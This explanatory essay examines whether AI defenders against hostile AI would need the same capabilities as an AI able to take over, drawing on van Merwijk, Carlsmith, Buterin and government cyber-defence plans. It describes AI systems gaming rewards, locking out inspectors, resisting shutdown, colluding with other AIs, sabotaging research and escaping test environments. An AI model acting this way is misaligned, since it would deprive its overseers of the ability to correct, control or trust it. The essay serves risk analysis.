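# Why Defending Against Dangerous AI Calls for the Capabilities That Are Most Dangerous in a Misaligned AI

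## The argument in outline and the ideas it rests on

People who fear a hostile AI, whether run by a rival state or out of human control, often propose defending against it with another powerful AI. Critics reply that such a defender would need much the same abilities as an AI that could seize power, and that giving it a protective job would not by itself make it safe. The dispute began with thought experiments about future systems, but by 2026 governments had started to plan real defenders, though far more limited ones.

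In July 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, published plans for a "Cyber Shield" that would use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, to defend the whole country. In May the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, had promised "machine speed cyber defense", as SecurityWeek reported. The NCSC's main reason is speed. According to Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the agency thinks that attack steps that once took weeks can now take minutes. The plan calls for automated scanning of critical British networks, "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend, and automatic nationwide blocking of known malicious sites. Individual organisations would control the agents.

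The US Army has a smaller scheme, Project Griffin, whose agents would read the feeds from its network sensors and act against intruders too fast for human analysts. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* that the Army's requirements include a record of every action, adjustable confidence thresholds, a master kill switch and an undo function. For now, the agents are meant to respond alongside a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", according to the Army's principal cyber adviser.

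Suppose a later government goes further and tells one AI to protect the country's networks from hostile AI. That system would have to monitor ordinary traffic on thousands of networks closely enough to spot one odd login, and perhaps watch people too, since an attacker can bribe or trick an employee. It would have to fix weaknesses before the enemy finds them, lock accounts, wipe infected machines, and possibly gain access to a foreign server where a copy of the hostile AI is running. If the evidence at three in the morning suggests, without proving, that an intruder is inside a power company's control system, a person or the AI would have a few minutes to decide whether to cut the company off.

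### The four steps

The case against trusting such a system has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Defence against a capable AI needs certain capabilities: surveillance, cyber operations, persuasion, fast independent action and broad authority.
2. These largely coincide with the capabilities an AI would need for a takeover.
3. The purpose that people assign to a system does not settle what goals it has.
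4. So a defender with the wrong goals is about as dangerous as the attacker it exists to stop.

A takeover means that an AI gains enough power that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace it. This is close to what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. In the argument about defenders, the AI has the capabilities because it is skilled at defence and the access because of its position. Its propensity remains uncertain, and premise 3 addresses that uncertainty.

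States have long relied on deterrence, but it may not remove the need for an AI defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence works on an adversary that perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes course. An AI outside human control that could copy itself and secure its own computing power might do none of this, and sanctions or lawsuits would have little effect on it. The paper therefore recommends monitoring, tighter secrecy about detection methods, and dedicated teams prepared in advance. People could do these tasks as well as machines, so the failure of deterrence only partly supports premise 1, which also depends on the claim that human teams would be too slow or too weak.

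The argument concerns five capabilities. Surveillance is watching networks, machines or people closely enough to notice an attack and trace its source. Cyber operations means finding weaknesses in computer systems and then repairing them, expelling an intruder or breaking in. Persuasion is getting people to believe or do something, such as installing a repair or handing over a password. Fast independent action is carrying out a chain of steps at machine speed without a person approving each one. Broad authority is the permission and practical means to act across many systems without asking.

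Authority differs from the rest because people grant it. A system may be very good at breaking into computers but have no connection to any valuable target. Bengio and colleagues similarly treat access (the channels through which a system can affect the world) and permissions (the actions it may take) as features of the setting, not of the model. A reader can therefore accept that a defender needs dangerous skills and still ask how much authority it must have.

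Premise 2 is also inexact. Lists of what a loss of control would require do not match the defender's list item for item. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions deception, persuasion, programming, cybersecurity and AI research. Bengio and colleagues include persuasion and autonomous planning, but also deception, evading oversight and self-copying. Cyber skill, persuasion and independent action clearly belong on both sides. Guarding a network does not obviously require evading one's own overseers, and neither list contains surveillance as such. The overlap could still widen in practice. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that national security work routinely involves withholding information and deceiving adversaries, so a defender in government service might have to learn some deception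 too.

Some of these skills already exist outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed only early signs of the relevant capabilities. By August, Lawrence reports, several leading companies had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a machine learning company, which an Army official called a "reality check". The attack was an accident and nothing like a takeover, but it did combine cyber operations and independent action in one system.

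Premises 1 to 3 show only that a defender's job does not rule out its having the wrong goals, so the conclusion in step 4 is conditional. Not every wrong goal would lead to a takeover. A defender that had learned to do as little as possible would defend badly, but it would not threaten any government. The dangerous goals are those that more power would help achieve. Many researchers think most goals are like this, because a system that has been switched off achieves nothing, so resisting shutdown helps with almost any aim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses this reasoning to reject the idea that people could simply switch off a superintelligent AI. It also quotes a more cautious view from Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

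"About as dangerous" is also a rough estimate, and it could be too high or too low. The people who run a defender can choose its access, monitor it and install a kill switch, none of which they can do to an enemy's system. But a defender starts inside with the passwords, so it doesn't have to break in as an attacker would, and the security staff who hunt intruders have no particular reason to hunt it.

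### Intention, mission and learned goals

Premise 3 depends on distinguishing three meanings of "purpose": the intention of the people who build or commission the system; the mission they assign it through instructions, scores and rules; and whatever goals the system has actually acquired in training. A goal here is an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards, across many situations and around obstacles, and having one does not require inner wishes or consciousness.

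In an AI system that defends a country, the government's intention, the system's mission and the goal it learns might all differ. The government intends that hospitals, banks and power stations keep working. The mission has to be something engineers can write down and measure, such as "prevent intrusions on these networks". In training, the engineers score the system on simulated attacks and deduct points for each intrusion alarm that stays on. The system could learn the goal of preventing intrusions or the goal of keeping alarms quiet, and in the simulations the two would look much the same. They would lead to different behavior once the easiest way to keep an alarm quiet was to turn off the sensor or lock out the inspectors who keep setting it off.

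Training can produce such gaps because engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The network is a program with up to trillions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading them. CNAS describes two ways a system with the wrong goal can still score well.

In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, the score is a poor measure of what people wanted. Researchers once used the judgements of people watching through a camera to train a robot arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching and so earned the reward. In the network defender example, the equivalent is a gap between what the government intended and the mission its engineers managed to write down.

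In goal misgeneralisation, the score is sound but the system still learns a goal other than the intended one. CNAS gives the example of an agent that learned to run through obstacle courses to a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end anyway. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical scores on every training course, so training could not favour one over the other. Only more varied courses, rather than a better written mission, would have closed the gap between the mission and the learned goal.

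Both examples are small and their consequences trivial. They show that the gap can exist and that ordinary testing can miss it when the tests resemble the training, but not how often it would appear in a system as capable as a national defender or how large it would be.

A gap between what people intend and what an AI does can also open while the system is at work, even when its mission was clear to the people who wrote it. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio imagines a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure. The system would have to work out the intermediate steps, or subgoals, for itself. It might conclude that it needs more data and experience, and that certain people are in the way. Harming them would be compatible with the order even though no one intended it. A more capable system finds more ways to carry out an order, including ways that the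 people who wrote it never considered.

### Misalignment, misuse and hijacking

A defender could do harm for reasons unrelated to its goals. The argument concerns only misalignment, and the other failures call for different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example in a national network defender |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend | It shuts inspectors out because their tests set off alarms |
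| Misuse | A person directs the system to do harm | A minister orders it to read the opposition's messages |
| Hijacking | An outside attacker takes control of the system | A foreign agency feeds it false instructions and it opens the networks it guards |
| Mistake | The system does harm without any harmful aim on anyone's part | It disconnects a hospital after misreading a routine update |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is, the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. A misaligned AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and the paper counts even an ingrained bias as "knowingly". The paper also judges misuse by the developer's wishes. That suits a hacker who abuses a commercial model, but it fits awkwardly when a government owns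 the defending AI and itself gives the harmful order. *Buck's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on AI safety by Buck, distinguishes weak actors who gain dangerous abilities from powerful actors who use AI to gain far more power over everyone else, such as a government leader staging a coup against the country's own constitution.

Solving misalignment would not remove the risk of misuse and might increase it, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants is more useful to an owner with bad intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that this trade-off is avoidable in principle.

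Army officials raised the danger of hijacking in Project Griffin. A product manager on the programme said that if agents roam the network and have weaknesses of their own, an adversary who attacks them leaves the Army exposed. A hijacked defender and a misaligned one may behave alike from the outside, and CNAS notes that many of the same detection tools work against both. Misalignment, though, can arise in training with no enemy present, and it can grow worse as a system becomes more capable. Mistakes differ most from misalignment in this last respect, because greater capability can prevent them. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an incoming Scud because of a timing error in its software, and 28 American soldiers died. A better Patriot would have saved them. But if a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, greater skill makes it better at hitting them.

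Real incidents may well mix these categories. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

### Where people disagree

Few people in this debate dispute premise 3 as stated, since the coin and the robot arm show that a system's learned goal can differ from its assigned purpose. They disagree about how often this happens in practice, and whether training a system for protective work at least makes bad goals less likely. If such training does so reliably, step 4 remains true but matters much less, because defenders with the wrong goals would be rare.

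Premises 1 and 2 are more contested. The NCSC itself says in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. This could be evidence against the overlap, or only a reminder that defenders must obey rules and keep services running while attackers need not. The four steps also assume, without stating it, that a single system must hold all five capabilities at once. Bengio and colleagues expect loss of control to require several capabilities working in combination over long periods, so it matters a great deal whether a country could divide the work among systems that each hold one or two. *Could a company overpower nations*, a forum post, describes the opposite extreme, in which one company's AI gets so far ahead of every other that the public might have no protection against it except that same AI.

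People take roughly three positions on these questions. The first is that any AI strong enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI is also strong enough to take it over, so everything depends on its goals. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* and the forum post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* present stronger and weaker versions of this view. The second, which is close to Carlsmith's view in *AI for AI safety*, is that many AIs doing limited work, such as repairing software and watching for rogue systems, could make the world hard to attack and keep power spread out, without any of them being able to disempower humanity. The third accepts that a strong defender is risky but holds that going without one is riskier. The US Department of Defense came close to this position in January 2026, when its AI strategy declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

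## The view that a defender strong enough to protect is strong enough to take over

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* replies to sceptics of AI risk who say that people can simply decline to build dangerous AI. Chris van Merwijk posted it in the early 2020s, after co-writing *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a well-known paper on how training can give an AI goals that its designers did not choose.

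The reply starts from the possibility that somebody will build a dangerous AI anyway. To protect themselves, people would have to guard every weakness it could exploit, prevent anyone from creating it, or stop it from gathering resources. Van Merwijk assumes that this work would fall to an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended, and claims that it would need "broadly speaking all the capabilities" of the AI it defends against. If so, humanity cannot protect itself permanently with weak AI. It has to build a system that could cause the catastrophe it fears, and rely on that system not to.

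More exactly, the claim is that a defender starting with the same resources as the attacker, such as money, computers and network connections, must be able to do all the damage the attacker could do. The defender may need some of these abilities at a higher or lower level than the attacker, and it may need others as well. The claim covers only defence that lasts indefinitely and does not itself harm humanity's potential. A weak AI that held off a strong one for a year, or did so permanently by disconnecting all computers from one another, would not be a counterexample.

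Van Merwijk makes no great claims for the post, describing the thesis as an old idea, not well argued for and perhaps too strong.

### Why attack and defence might take the same skills

An attacker has to find and exploit one weakness, while a defender has to find and close all of them. Van Merwijk points out that both tasks need the same model of the world. Someone trying to break into a power company's control system and someone trying to protect it must both know how the operating system handles memory, how the engineers log in from home, and what mistakes a tired programmer is likely to make.

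Defenders against dangerous AI also have to do the same search for weaknesses as attackers. In much ordinary security work, defenders can let someone else find a weakness, then study the break-in and repair the damage. But when one successful attack would do irreparable harm, they have to find the weakness before any attacker does.

Two sides can be unequal overall and still be evenly matched in particular fights. An occupying army and the guerrillas resisting it are fighting very different wars, but when their patrols meet in a village, both need marksmanship, tactics and coordination for the same reasons. Something similar could happen between AIs. The defender may have the law and most of the world's computers on its side, but if both systems are running on the same machine, each has to take control from the other and keep its own.

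Van Merwijk offers two analogies. Terrorists and the security services who hunt them both carry guns and look for weak points, but the security services also need skills, such as tracking suspects, that terrorists can mostly do without. In computing, malicious hackers whose motives change can go to work in security, and security professionals could write malware if they wanted to. The second analogy fits a misaligned defender better, because the person's skills stay the same and only the motive changes. However, it is drawn from people working on rather insecure systems. A commenter on the post objected that very few people on either side understand computers thoroughly, so we observe only people with partial knowledge. Van Merwijk answered that both sides still have basically the same kind of knowledge, at the level their work requires. That seems right about today's specialists, but it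 leaves open whether attackers and defenders would still share the same knowledge if software were much harder to break.

The thesis fits biology less well. Van Merwijk grants in the same discussion that causing a pandemic that kills everyone and preventing one are clearly different problems, so anyone who thinks they require the same skills has to argue for it. Good masks and quick tests work against many germs, and the people who make them don't need to know how to design a new germ.

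The post admits an exception of this kind. An attacker has to show that a vulnerability exists, while a defender has to show that none does. Checking every possibility one by one would be hopeless, but some countermeasures rule out a whole class of attacks at once, without anyone having to understand the particular attacks in it. Van Merwijk's example is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property, which calls for abilities very different from a hacker's. The team behind seL4, a small operating system kernel, did this for their software. It is unclear how much of the world people could harden this way, and the more they could, the weaker the thesis.

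### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *AI for AI safety* in March 2025. He is more hopeful than van Merwijk, but his vocabulary makes it easier to state the pessimists' view precisely.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AIs help build more capable AIs. In the other, AIs that people can safely use help make AI safer, which lets people use stronger ones. He wants the safety loop to stay ahead of the capability loop or restrain it, and he thinks the best time for this work is what he calls the "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to radically improve humanity's handling of AI risk but have no real option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The "spicy zone" comes next, when AIs could disempower humanity and people are trusting them not to.

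The spicy zone includes both an AI that might barely manage a takeover with the help of a dozen others and one that could easily do it alone. Carlsmith thinks people are more exposed when AIs have more routes to power, when those routes are easier, and when fewer AIs would have to cooperate.

He is not sure that a sweet spot exists. On what he calls the "no sweet spot view", by the time AIs are good enough to help radically, they are already able to disempower humanity. A milder worry is that AI will improve so fast that the sweet spot is too brief to matter. People might also fail to get the work out of AIs that are capable of it.

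The argument about defenders is a special case of the no sweet spot view. Let U be the capability at which an AI becomes useful for some protective job, and T the capability at which it could take over despite people's countermeasures. The job has a sweet spot if U is lower than T. When the job is to stop a hostile AI, U depends on how capable that AI is, and if van Merwijk is right, U is roughly the attacker's own level. If the attacker is strong enough to take over, which is the case people fear, its level is at least T. U is then roughly T or higher, so a useful defender could also take over, which puts it in the spicy zone. The argument rules out a sweet spot only for defence against attackers this strong, not for other jobs or for defence against weaker attackers.

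The derivation has a weakness, however, because it uses T for both the level at which an *attacker* could take over and the level at which a *defender* could, and these need not be the same. The defender's inside access lowers its T, and its owners' controls raise it. The argument holds only if the defender's T is no higher than the attacker's, or only slightly higher.

Measuring capability on a single scale is also crude. One commenter on the essay called it an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and Carlsmith replied that he had already acknowledged it as a simplification. The simplification matters more for defenders than for AI in general, because a system could be very good at proving software correct and very bad at planning a coup. It may then be unclear what it means for a defender to be "stronger than the attacker".

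Many people who hold the pessimistic view see the need for such a defender as a reason to stop, rather than a reason to hurry up and build one. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who find an "ordering error" in plans that use AI to solve the alignment problem, because people need to solve alignment before they can use the AIs safely. He understands the leaders of MIRI, the research institute behind *AGI Ruin*, to think that even unaided humans can't solve the problem, and that people should first enhance human intelligence, which would probably require a long global pause in AI development.

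### Which protective jobs need dangerous power

Carlsmith lists many varied protective uses of AI, which he sorts by whether they make AI safer, improve judgements of risk or help people to restrain AI development. Sorting them by how much they would add to an AI's ability to take over groups them differently. The ratings below are judgements about each use taken alone, and are not Carlsmith's.

| Protective use | What the AI would need | Relevance to takeover |
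|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and testing for risks | Good judgement and access to the AIs under test | Low |
| Diagnostics, vaccines and other defences against biological weapons | Knowledge of biology, some of it useful to a weapon maker | Low to moderate |
| Securing the world's software | Skill at finding flaws, and access to source code | Moderate, and high if the AI can install its own changes |
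| Detecting AI manipulation of people | An understanding of how persuasion works | Moderate |
| Research on aligning AI | Access to the training of other AIs | Low over the outside world, high over future AIs |
| Negotiating agreements, or explaining the risks to the public | The trust of leaders or of a large audience | Moderate |
| Competing in the economy, so that rogue AIs find less to gain | Money, customers and contracts | Moderate for each AI, high for all of them together |
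| Watching for rogue AIs | Sight of enormous amounts of data | High |
| Monitoring computer chips and inspecting AI projects | Access to rivals' most secret facilities | High |
| Offensive cyber operations to shut down dangerous projects | The ability to break into well-defended computers | Very high |
| Direct military enforcement | Weapons | Very high |

Carlsmith singles out military enforcement as one of the scariest uses on the list. He also thinks different kinds of work may have different sweet spots. For example, AI might become useful for helping people coordinate before it becomes useful for alignment research.

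People can do most of the jobs near the top of the table early, before any particular enemy exists. An AI that designs a cheap diagnostic test, for example, has no opponent. The symmetry thesis is most convincing for the jobs at the bottom, which become necessary when somebody is already building or running an AI that the earlier measures cannot contain. If the dangerous project has strong cybersecurity, breaking into it is exactly what an attacker would do, and reorganizing the work won't make it less aggressive.

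People can't simply pick the safe uses from the table, though. Proving that software is secure doesn't reveal what a rogue AI is doing on its own computers. The uses can also work against one another. Carlsmith mentions "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal in which states deter each other from reckless AI projects by being able to sabotage them. Some versions rely on cyberattacks. If AI made everybody's computers very hard to break into, rogue AIs would have fewer places to go, but governments also couldn't use cyberattacks to shut down a reckless rival's project, and might have to consider bombing it.

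### Skill is not opportunity

Van Merwijk's test gives the attacker and the defender the same resources. Real attackers and defenders will rarely be so evenly matched, and a takeover requires more than skill. Police officers have guns and know how to use them, yet in most countries they do not overthrow the government, because their colleagues are also armed, the courts and the treasury are outside the force, and most officers have no wish to try. Armies, which are much stronger than anyone else in their country, overthrow governments more often than police do.

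In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith distinguishes shaping what an AI wants, which he calls "motivation control", from shaping the options it has, which he calls "option control". He thinks safety can come from a mixture of the two, as it does with people, where parents teach children that theft is wrong and shops also lock their doors.

His example is an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under another name. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she dreads getting caught, and how content she is with her job. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that success is worth 100 to her after allowing for the guilt, failure is worth −80, and carrying on as normal is worth 20. At even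 odds the theft is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10, so she keeps working. If weaker company controls raised her chance of success to 95%, the theft would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 80 = 91, and she would steal even though her character had not changed.

A defender with the skill to take over might have goals that nobody intended and still do its job, because rebellion would probably fail. People who write about AI takeover have often skipped this complication by assuming an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. If such an AI can win easily and by many routes, it need not fear failure, and its inhibitions are unlikely to block every route. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough to make it take over.

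The question, then, is whether a defender would have that sort of lead. A defender that only matched its enemies would not, at least while they were around to get in its way. But the thesis concerns defence that lasts indefinitely. A defender that prevents every hostile AI from ever gathering resources has removed some of the rivals that might have checked it, and it must stay strong enough to stop the next one. A successful defender is therefore more dangerous than one that is still fighting, unless something else checks it.

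I think Carlsmith's account of what that something would have to be supports the pessimists better than anything in van Merwijk's post does.

He thinks heavily restricting a superintelligent AI would take a great deal of roughly superintelligent work, which people might have to get from other potentially dangerous AIs. Those AIs could collude. If one AI's job is to check another for attempts to seize power, it could recognise an attempt and approve it anyway. The AIs could also each stop obeying people for their own reasons, without coordinating. Copies of one model are especially likely to go wrong together, because they share the same training and nobody would know exactly what it had taught them. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of models that different companies train in similar ways.

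Carlsmith lists other sources of restraint. People still have their existing power and institutions. Some AI systems do not plan or pursue goals in the world, and much of the work of guarding a dangerous AI, such as looking for hidden back doors in code, seems not to need long-range planning. He adds that some settings might favour defence enough for weaker minds to contain stronger ones. If there are many such settings, van Merwijk's conclusion that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI is false, but Carlsmith doesn't claim that there are many. He expects that, by default, the path to superintelligence leads to a point where humanity keeps its power only if the AIs do not seek it or active efforts to restrict them succeed.

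### More capability than the attacker, or less

A defender's job is in some ways harder than an attacker's. The defender has to cover every opening and find hidden enemies while keeping hospitals running. But it has time to prepare before the attack, and currently nearly all resources belong to people who want to be safe.

Commenters under the post argued about how much that ownership is worth. One raised the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that humans can do whatever a misaligned AI can do to gain influence, with a similar return. If humans begin with most of the world's resources and have aligned AIs as good as the misaligned ones, they can keep their share by copying the misaligned AIs' strategy, though they will usually have better options. A state, for example, could respond to terrorists by secretly shooting people, as the terrorists do, but it can use courts and detectives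 instead.

Van Merwijk replied that the symmetry thesis sets a lower limit on how capable a defending AI must be, and strategy-stealing sets an upper limit. Together they would mean that a defender has to match its attacker but need not exceed it, though van Merwijk suspects that neither is quite right. The upper limit depends on humans starting with the larger share of resources, and on a larger share bringing a proportionate return. It also does not show that the defender's own goals are aligned, because strategy-stealing assumes that humans already have aligned AIs.

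Acting early could reduce the capability a defender needs. A rogue AI that has just copied itself onto one rented server has the same skills as it will have a year later, when it may also have money, thousands of machines and people working for it. Stopping it on the first day might take only an alert technician with permission to switch off the server. But a person or a system would have to watch rented servers all the time and be allowed to switch them off on thin evidence. Early defence therefore needs less skill but more authority, and a country that chose it to avoid building a stronger AI would be moving down the table above, towards surveillance and inspection.

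A sweet spot looks fairly likely for alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that an AI able to cause a loss of control would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. He infers that somebody will probably have an AI capable of the research for at least some period before any loss of control. The period could be short, and capable AIs might sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Still, an AI doing research can work under close supervision and without access to the power grid, and people can test much of what it produces by experiment. If the research went well, people could use it to build a defender whose goals they had better reason to trust, though that defender would still be in the spicy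 zone.

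## The view that the world can be hardened and power spread out

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to need such a defender less. A hostile AI, whoever made it and whatever its goals, has less to attack if most buildings filter their air, important software has almost no security holes, and people have their own tools for spotting scams. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, because some inventions protect against the harm that others do, and the pursuit of profit won't reliably produce them. Buterin's programme, d/acc ("decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do damage, and would favour those that don't give a central authority more power.

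Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, connects these two aims by arguing that free societies do best where defence is easy. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest, who may well have started out as everybody's protector. He also distrusts protectors because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He gives the example of Covid, where governments paid for research that may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

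### The quarrel with *AI 2027*

In July 2025 Buterin applied these ideas to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and its AI acquires goals hostile to its makers. In one ending the company slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. In the other the company keeps racing China, and the US government deploys the AI throughout its military. The American and Chinese AIs cooperate, a system called Consensus-1 ends up in control, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them.

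Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive later than 2027, but he mainly objects to the scenario's ending. In it, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though people have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings. He calls his arguments speculative, like the scenario.

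He concludes that more of the defence should "armor the sheep" and less should "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting every wolf requires one power to watch everyone everywhere, which rival states would see as a threat. A powerful AI could also capture the surveillance system and use it to attack. An AI that captured a national network defender, for instance, could see the country's network traffic and cut off a hospital, while one that captured an office ventilation system could do little more than make the air stale.

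### What the armour requires

Buterin proposes defending against germs with cleaner air, constant testing and stronger immune systems. He guesses that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, that telling people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to immunity in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an eighteenfold cut. An outbreak dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. By a common estimate, someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a cut of that size would be just about enough. But Buterin puts the combined effect at "perhaps 10-20x", and at the lower end measles would still spread. The estimate also depends on most buildings having the equipment and on people who test positive staying at home.

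He doesn't need the measures to work perfectly, because an AI that already holds a comfortable position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. Unlike the threat of sanctions, this deterrence would work on an AI that doesn't fear punishment, as long as it can estimate its chances of success.

These defences vary widely in the skill and authority they require. Filters and lamps take ordinary engineering and a building owner's permission, and no AI has to run them. Detecting an unknown virus in the air takes more knowledge of biology, as well as data on where people are falling ill, though Buterin hopes cryptography can let devices share readings without compromising anyone's privacy. Designing treatments for a new pathogen takes knowledge that would also help someone make a weapon. Buterin also imagines a wearable device that makes medicines and injects them into its owner in real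 time. Anyone who controlled millions of these devices could harm their owners directly, without a bioweapon. Defences are therefore safest when they are simple, unlike Buterin's most futuristic ones.

For computers he expects defence to win in the long run, and admits that this is more optimistic than mainstream opinion among security experts. He argues that while only the attacker has a superhuman bug finder, it will find plenty of bugs, but once software developers have one too, they can run it before each release and leave the attacker with nothing to find. He also counts on sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it doesn't expose the rest of the machine. Flaws would remain in unimportant software, where companies would rather add features, and in cases where human intentions are hard to write down, but he thinks neither kind matters for the systems that keep people alive.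 He dismisses the second kind too quickly. A hospital's access rules, for example, have to specify which nurse can override a pump's dose limit in an emergency, and that intention is hard to write down.

An AI that finds bugs needs much of an attacker's skill but very little authority, because it can read the code and report problems while a person installs the repairs. The plan depends on good bug finders being widely available, which means attackers will have them too. It also depends on cryptography. Ishtiaque (2026) reported in October, in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, that Buterin himself now feared for the cryptography that protects digital money and private messages. If mathematicians or AIs break it, software that relies on it will fail even if it has no bugs.

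To counter manipulation, Buterin wants a more fragmented media landscape and an AI on each person's own device, loyal to that person, that points out tricks and falsehoods. The user and this slightly weaker AI would face the superhuman persuader together. The AI needs to understand persuasion, and although it has no formal power, it sees whatever its owner sees and has the owner's trust. If time is short, Buterin would settle for equipping the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the important decisions. But if they all chose the same product, an attacker would only have to corrupt that product.

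The measures also depend on one another. Buterin says the biological ones will work only if the hostile AI does not control local police and other physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. He admits he is unsure whether physical security will stay out of the AI's control, since governments might get lazy and all rely on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir.

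### Advantages that only a defender has

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has studied more closely how far the layout of computer networks favours defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that defence has the edge and nine that attack does, and considers how better AI would affect each. Lohn concludes that the subject has too many sides for a single verdict. But three of the arguments for defence describe things that an outside attacker can hardly do.

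Defenders decide which machines connect to which, who may do what, and whether to run a risky program at all, and they can settle much of this before the system goes live. With expert AI advice, a small water company could set up its network as well as a big bank does, and might even be harder to attack because it has less to protect.

Defenders can openly watch their own networks, recording what comes in and what each machine is doing. Today they throw away much of this data because people can't read it all, but an AI could.

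Defenders can also use as much computing power as they can afford, whereas an intruder must either borrow the victim's machines or send data out, and both risk discovery. For example, a defender could easily search a gigabyte of its own software for flaws, but an intruder trying the same search would risk getting caught. For some tasks, then, the defender can use a more capable AI than the intruder can.

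This weakens van Merwijk's symmetry thesis, because the two sides have unequal resources inside a defender's own network. Their jobs can also differ. Lohn points out that hiding malicious code inside a running program is not much like finding it and shutting it down.

These advantages have limits. An attacker can search open-source software for weaknesses on its own computers, where no defender can see it. Conventional wisdom is also that the best attackers will eventually get into any network, and Lohn thinks this would stop being true only if defenders found most of the flaws first or made much more software provably secure. Attackers can also target a defending AI. Tricking it into wiping machines or shutting down services might do more harm than breaking in, and in the past more capable AI has generally offered more ways to deceive it.

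All three advantages belong to whoever runs the network's defence. A misaligned AI in that position would set the permissions, read and perhaps edit the logs, and have the powerful computers. The advantages that help an honest defender hold off a more capable outsider would therefore also help a dishonest defender hold off everyone else. Buterin's answer is to have many defenders.

### One guardian or many

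Buterin worries about the common idea that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI, make sure it is aligned and help it win. If it turned out to be misaligned, nobody would have any countermeasures left. He thinks it would probably also end up closely tied to the military, where many alignment methods are less likely to work. He would rather have many defenders that answer to different parties, such as a city, a hospital or a household, so that the others can resist one that goes wrong. A single dominant AI also invites misuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few company executives or officials could gain exclusive access to AI that excels at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

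Suppose, for illustration, that each AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned. With a single guardian, the chance of having no aligned guardian is 20%. With five, if their failures are independent, that chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Five guardians are worse than one if a single rogue AI can destroy everything, but far better if the aligned ones can hold out against it. Spreading power out therefore makes sense only in a world that is already hard to attack, so Buterin needs both parts of his view, hardening the world and spreading out power.

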